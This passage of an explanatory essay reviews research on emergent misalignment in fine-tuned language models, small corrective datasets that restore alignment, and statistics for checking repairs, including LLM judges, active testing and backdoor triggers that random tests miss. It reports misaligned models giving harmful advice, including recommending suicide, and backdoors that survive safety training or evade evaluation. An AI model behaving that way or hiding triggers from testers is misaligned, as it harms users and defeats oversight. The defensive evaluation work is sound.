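The persona features are another way to look for hidden effects. When only 5% of the training data was bad, GPT-4o's misalignment score was still zero, but its toxic persona feature was already more active. A model's self-ratings may be less useful, because they are also answers to plain questions and could miss whatever the standard questions miss. Still, *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful than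 the same models do before the bad training or after realignment.

The repeated cycles of misalignment and repair in Rao and colleagues' experiments don't show that the repair was superficial. The risky advice had misaligned the original model, so it should be able to misalign even a perfectly repaired model. If the repair had left some misalignment behind, misaligning the model a second time would take fewer examples than the first.

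### Restoring behaviour the model already had

The simplest explanation for why such small corrections work is that the model had already learned to behave well before it was trained on the bad data, and the good examples restore that behaviour. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best evidence for this in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*. They misaligned GPT-4.1 by training it to express unpopular artistic tastes, then tried four corrections of 2,000 examples each: correct financial advice, correct medical advice, general-knowledge questions, and a task in which the model picked which of two news summaries it had written. All four corrections reduced average misalignment over four tests from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.03 for the original model.

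The right answer in the summary task is just "1" or "2", so those examples can't have taught the model what good advice looks like. Not all further training helps, though. When the researchers assigned the answers at random, the task made misalignment worse in two open models. The type of correction also mattered more in those models than in GPT-4.1. On Qwen2.5-32B, correct advice worked best and recognising summaries worked worst.

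The repair experiments differ in almost every respect, including how they measure misalignment, so only large differences between them mean much.

| Study and model | Bad data | Correction | Misalignment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o | insecure code | about 140 secure-code answers | 0.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o | insecure code | about 140 health answers | 0.5% |
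| Rao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B | risky financial advice | about 40 safe answers, much longer than the bad ones | sharply lower |
| Epifano, Qwen2.5-14B | bad medical advice and chat | 1,712 corrected answers of similar length | 2.4% |
| Tagade and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | unpopular artistic tastes | 2,000 examples of any of four kinds | 0.05 to 0.08, averaged over four tests |
| Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4o | insecure code | 10,000 helpful conversations | near 0%, or 0.41% with a coding instruction |

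It is less certain which earlier training the correction restores. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that were better aligned at the start tended to lose more alignment, and they describe emergent misalignment as the erosion of existing alignment. They also allow that such models may be more sensitive to fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the normal version did. The bad data must therefore disturb more than the habit of refusing harmful requests.

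An older experiment suggests that much of what a small correction brings out can come from pretraining alone. Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, fine-tuned GPT-3 models on only 80 curated texts that reflected a chosen set of values. This shifted the models' behaviour towards those values, more strongly in larger models. GPT-3 had not first been trained as a careful assistant, so the texts could not have restored that behaviour. They more likely made the model favour one of the many ways of writing it had learned in pretraining.

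Eighty texts of this kind also cost much more than 80 class labels. Under the paper's instructions, writers of encyclopedic answers had to check the facts, leave out opinion and write 100 to 400 words. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) says the process takes a lot of labour, time and money.

If a small correction mostly restores or selects existing behaviour, it should fail when the model has no suitable behaviour to draw on. One example is the version of GPT-4o without safety training. Even before any bad fine-tuning, it gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, and about half of those recommended suicide to users who had asked for help with an ordinary problem. Fine-tuning it on harmless human-written text raised misalignment to as much as triple the original level, mostly by making the same faults more common. Wang and colleagues don't know how general this is, but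 it shows that a little harmless data doesn't reliably improve every model.

Knowledge and skill also recover less completely than aligned behaviour. After training on the 1,712 corrections, Epifano's model rarely gave misaligned answers, but its medical answers still scored 10.5 points below the original model's 85.5 out of 100. Some backdoors survive safety training, which is another reason not to generalise from these easy repairs.

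The retailer could therefore reasonably hope that two hundred good conversations would bring back the polite, careful assistant it had before fine-tuning. But if that assistant had never learned which of the shop's fabrics shrink in the wash, the conversations could correct its answers only about the fabrics they mentioned.

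## Checking that a correction worked

Testing a correction can take far more trusted labels than making it. About 140 good examples were used to repair the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Showing that the repaired model gives a bad answer less than once in a thousand would require checking about 3,000 answers and finding no bad ones.

### The rule of three

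Suppose a model fails on a share $p$ of inputs, and we check $n$ inputs chosen at random. The chance of finding no failures is

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn},$$

which falls to 5% when $pn=\ln 20\approx 3$. If the failure rate were above $3/n$, a test would come out clean less than 5% of the time. A clean test therefore puts the rate below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. Two hundred clean checks rule out a failure rate above 1.5%, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes 3,000. If one of the 3,000 checks finds a failure, the limit rises to about 0.16%.

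The rule assumes that each check is a new random draw from the inputs that matter. Wang and colleagues' repaired model gave roughly a thousand answers, only one of them ambiguous, but they were all to the same 44 questions. A model that never misbehaves on 44 randomly chosen questions could still misbehave on up to 7% of similar questions.

The labels must also be more reliable than the model. If an expert wrongly rejects 1% of good answers, 3,000 checks of a perfect model will produce about 30 false alarms. For professional work like that in *GDPval*, where one comparison took over an hour, 3,000 checks would take more than a year and a half of full-time work, and the experts would often disagree about the result.

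### Accuracy in small groups

When a test does find failures, the usual 95% confidence interval for an accuracy $\hat a$ measured on $n$ examples is

$$\hat a\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat a(1-\hat a)}{n}}.$$

The Waterbirds validation set has 133 images of waterbirds on land. If a model's worst-group accuracy, measured on that many images, is 93%, the 95% confidence interval is plus or minus 4.3 points. A test of that size couldn't reliably distinguish deep feature reweighting, at 92.9%, from fine-tuning on the trusted images alone, at 89.3%.

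Narrowing the interval to one percentage point either way would take about 2,500 examples from the worst group. In CelebA, where 0.9% of the photographs show blond men, a person would have to check about 290,000 random photographs to find that many. The training and validation sets together contain fewer than 183,000.

The formula is also too optimistic for small samples. If the model classifies all fifty of the retailer's test pictures correctly, the formula gives 100% plus or minus zero, whereas the rule of three allows a failure rate of up to 6%. Wilson's interval is more reliable for small samples. In the Waterbirds example it runs from 87.3% to 96.2%, extending further below 93% than above it. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, notes that existing advice on AI evaluation relies on the simple formula even though many custom test sets are too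 small for it.

Using the lowest accuracy among several groups adds a bias in the other direction. If a model is 93% accurate in each of four groups, and each has 133 test examples, the lowest of the four measured accuracies will be about 90.7% on average. A repair that worked equally well in every group can therefore appear to have worked less well in one.

### Splitting 500 labels

Examples used to fit a correction can't also test whether it worked. In deep feature reweighting, for instance, the final layer could correctly classify every image it was fitted on while still relying on the background.

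A subtler problem is that tuning a model on the test pictures inflates its score. Suppose the retailer tries ten settings, each of which gives a model that is really 80% accurate, and compares them on the same fifty pictures. Some models will score higher than others by chance, and the best score will average about 88% if their errors are independent. The models would probably share many errors, which would reduce the inflation but not remove it. The same thing happens when the retailer tests a model, adjusts it because the score was poor, and tests it again on the same pictures.

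The table shows some ways to split a budget of 500 labels over ten equally common classes.

| Fitting | Tuning | Testing | Fitting examples per class | Interval at 90% accuracy | Failure rate ruled out by a clean test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 100 | 30 | ± 5.9 points | above 3% |
| 200 | 100 | 200 | 20 | ± 4.2 points | above 1.5% |
| 100 | 100 | 300 | 10 | ± 3.4 points | above 1% |

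The retailer can reuse the tuning labels by refitting the model on them after choosing the settings. The test labels have to stay separate, and even if the retailer used all 500 labels for testing, it could only rule out a failure rate above 0.6%.

### Using a model as a judge

A language model can grade thousands of answers for very little money, but its grades are untrusted data. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to use a small trusted sample to remove the bias from a large number of such grades. If $f$ is the judge's grade and $y$ the trusted one, and there are $n$ answers with both grades and $N$ with only the judge's, the estimate of the average true grade is

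$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(\tilde x_i)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f(x_j)-y_j\big).$$

The first average is what the judge reports. The second is how far the judge was off on the trusted sample. The variance is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f-y)}{n}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N},$$

and since $N$ is large, the first term decides the result. The judge saves labels only if $f-y$ varies less than $y$ itself.

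Suppose the retailer's repaired assistant has answered 10,200 customers. An expert grades 200 randomly chosen answers, and a judge grades all 10,200.

| 200 answers | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Expert accepts | 176 | 4 |
| Expert rejects | 10 | 10 |

The judge accepts 93% of these answers and the expert accepts 90%, so the judge's acceptance rate is 3 points too high. If it accepts 92% of the other 10,000, the corrected estimate is 89%. The 95% interval is plus or minus 3.7 points, compared with 4.2 for the expert's grades alone. The judge's uncorrected grades would give 92% plus or minus half a point, but that interval doesn't account for the judge's bias.

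A weight $\lambda$ on the judge's grades improves on this:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(\tilde x_i)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(y_j-\lambda f(x_j)\big).$$

With $\lambda=0$ the judge has no influence, and with $\lambda=1$ this is the original estimator. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, however biased the judge. The best weight depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the judge's grades and the true ones, and makes the $n$ trusted labels worth about

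$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac{n}{n+N}\right)}$$

labels used alone. In the example, $\rho^2$ is 0.32 and the best weight is about 0.65, which narrows the interval to 3.5 points. The expert's 200 labels are then worth about 290. The judge agreed with the expert 93% of the time, but most of that agreement was on good answers. It missed half of the bad ones.

High agreement with human graders is a poor reason to skip the correction. In Arawjo's simulations, one judge had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 with human graders (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Tests on the judge's uncorrected grades still showed a difference between equally good systems about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

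The correction requires that the expert choose the answers to grade at random and that nobody adjust the judge on those answers. Arawjo counts even rewording the judge's instructions after looking at the disagreements as a violation, because the judge then looks more accurate than it is. The best weight also has to be estimated from the data, which reduces precision somewhat. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that a judge whose grades correlate with the truth helps only above a minimum number of trusted labels, and that an uncorrelated one makes the estimate worse. Arawjo recommends collecting at least 30 labels for each system tested and using a judge only if its $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4.

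### Why the saving is at most half

The judge saves the fewest trusted labels when a model is too good for people to grade cheaply, which is also when using a judge is most tempting. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of this type can cut the number of trusted labels by more than half.

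A short calculation shows where the two comes from. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, so its grades have variance $a(1-a)$. Let $r$ be the probability that an answer is right given the judge's verdict. The variance that remains once we know the verdict is the average of $r(1-r)$, which is at least half the average of $\min(r,1-r)$. That last average is the error rate of the best possible guess based on the verdict. If the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the model is right, we can't do better than to guess "right" every time, and we will be wrong $1-a$ of the time. So

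$$1-\rho^2\ \ge\ \frac{(1-a)/2}{a(1-a)}=\frac{1}{2a}.$$

Each trusted label is then worth at most $2a$ labels, which is always below two. For a 90% accurate model, the limit is 1.8.

The theorem assumes that grades are either right or wrong, the trusted labels are a random sample, the estimate is unbiased, the method treats the judge as a black box, and the judge is right at least half the time. Dorner and colleagues extended the limit to judges that give probabilities, but only for prediction-powered inference. If the judge makes $\epsilon$ times as many mistakes as the model, the limit becomes $2/\epsilon$, so a judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model could in principle make each label worth eight.

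The measured savings were usually smaller than the theorem allows. On MMLU exam questions, the best possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities raised this gain slightly above two for one model that was 5% less accurate than its judge. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 compared chatbot answers in place of experts, the best possible gain was always below two.

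The assumption about accuracy fails when grading is much easier than the task. A simple program can tell whether a model has switched to German, so checking for that backdoor hardly needs an expert. But careful repairs make it harder to find a judge more accurate than the model. If a corrected model is right 99.9% of the time, a judge with 99% accuracy makes mistakes ten times as often.

Later work has mostly calculated how much a given judge reduces the number of human grades needed. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) calculates how many human grades a study needs alongside the judge's to match the precision of $n^*$ human grades alone. The number can't fall below $n^*(1-\rho^2)$, however many answers the judge grades. With $n^*=200$ and $\rho^2=0.7$, the minimum is 60, and 65 are enough if the judge grades 2,000 answers. A correlation that high cuts the number of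 human grades by more than half, so by the theorem it requires a judge more accurate than the model. The calculation also needs an estimate of $\rho^2$ from a pilot study, which uses trusted labels too.

Another correction divides by the judge's measured ability to tell good answers from bad. If the judge accepts a share $t$ of good answers, a share $b$ of bad ones and a share $q$ of all answers, the estimated accuracy is $(q-b)/(t-b)$. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a corrected judge can estimate accuracy better than human grades alone, but only for some combinations of the judge's error rates and the model's accuracy.

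### Comparing the model before and after

To save labels, the retailer might measure the judge's error rates on the faulty assistant's answers and reuse them for the repaired assistant. This is risky because the repair changes the answers being judged. Judges tend to favour long answers, and the safe answers that realigned a model in Rao and colleagues' experiments were much longer than the risky ones. In the retailer's example, $t$ is 0.98 and $b$ is 0.5. If the judge accepted 2 percentage points more answers only because they were longer, dividing by 0.48 to adjust for the judge's errors would turn that into an apparent improvement of about 4 points.

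*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) measured the problem on 20 pairs of successive coding agents, using software tests as the trusted grades. Reusing the judge's error rates from the old version of the agent raised the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Skipping the correction also caused problems. In 8 of 60 comparisons, the judge's uncorrected grades indicated an improvement that the software tests couldn't establish.

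Grading both versions on the same tasks, with fresh trusted labels, avoids this bias, but the judge then saves very little. With 80 labelled tasks, it narrowed the interval by only 5%, about as much as nine more labelled tasks would have. Two versions of a model usually succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks, so the judge has to detect the few on which they differ. If the two versions' results have correlation $r$ and the judge's errors on them have correlation $r_e$, Li shows that under simplifying assumptions the judge's gain shrinks by a factor of

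$$\frac{1-r}{1-r_e}.$$

When $r=0.6$ and $r_e=0$, a judge that makes each label worth 1.5 labels for grading one model makes it worth only 1.2 in the comparison.

### Looking where failures are likely

Most inputs in a random check are ones the model handles well. Stratified testing divides the inputs into groups, checks some groups more heavily, and weights the results by each group's real size. It is very effective at detecting a large failure when the tester knows which group to check. For example, if a backdoor repair cut accuracy on scarves from 90% to 38%, ten pictures of scarves would usually reveal it. Pruning caused a proportionally similar drop in accuracy on one CIFAR-100 class.

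Neyman allocation is the best way to divide checks among groups when estimating overall accuracy. It makes the number of checks in each group proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its results. A group with a 50% failure rate should therefore get about 16 times as many checks per input as a group with a 0.1% failure rate. The tester has to know roughly what those rates are before checking, so *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses an approximate version.

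When a judge already grades every answer, concentrating human grading where the judge is poor may only slightly reduce the number of human grades needed. In one of Kim's examples, the judge is good on half of the answers ($\rho^2=0.8$) and poor on the other half (0.3). Concentrating human grading on the second half reduces the human grades needed from about 101 to 94. The largest reduction Kim reports is 12.9%.

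Active testing chooses inputs one at a time. A second model, the surrogate, predicts where the tested model is likely to be wrong, and the tester draws those inputs more often. An input with twice the usual chance of selection then counts about half as much, which keeps the estimate unbiased. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, built a surrogate by showing a language model a few labelled examples in its prompt. This typically reduced the squared error of the estimate by 25% to 50% compared with random testing. A 50% reduction is about what random testing would achieve with twice as many labels.

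Active testing failed on one set of film-review sentences because many of the supposedly trusted labels were wrong. Of the 45 sentences on which the tested model had the highest loss, 75% were mislabelled. A good surrogate predicts no failure on such a sentence and so rarely selects it, which means the false failure gets a large weight when the sentence is selected. A weaker surrogate did better on the same data. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, combined active testing with a judge's grades and sought out inputs where the judge was likely to be wrong. They gave every input at least a small chance of being selected, in case the surrogate was mistaken. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) makes a similar adjustment for rankings in which earlier results determine which models people compare next.

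Inputs that look safe still need to be checked. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 10,000 answers. An expert checks all 100, then a random 200 of the others, and finds nothing wrong with the 200. By the rule of three, up to 1.5% of the unflagged answers could still be bad, which is almost 150 answers, more than the judge flagged.

### Triggers that never appear in the test

A random test can find a backdoor only if it includes the trigger. If 250 of the retailer's million pictures contain a grey square, the retailer would need to draw about 12,000 at random for a 95% chance of seeing one. Once the model is in use, the trigger may not appear until the attacker uses it. The model could then pass a test on a million ordinary inputs and still have the backdoor, because the rule of three covers only inputs like those in the test. A trigger such as a future date can't occur in any sample of past inputs.

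One response is to estimate how often triggers occur in real use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for doing this with an imperfect detector. If the detector fires on a share $\alpha_1$ of inputs with the trigger, stays silent on a share $\alpha_0$ of the others, and fires on a share $\hat q$ of all inputs, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{\hat q-(1-\alpha_0)}{\alpha_0+\alpha_1-1}.$$

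Suppose both shares are 95% and the trigger appears in one input in 10,000. With 10,000 inputs, the standard error is about 0.24 percentage points, 24 times the number we want to measure. We also need to know $\alpha_1$, and measuring it requires examples that contain the trigger.

Searching for the trigger directly doesn't need many human labels if a program can recognise the bad behaviour, but there are too many possibilities to try. A thousand rare words can form a billion three-word sequences. If the retailer tries a thousand sequences and nothing happens, it has ruled out only those thousand. It can't use the rule of three to conclude that the other 999,999,000 are probably safe, because the attacker needs only one working trigger.
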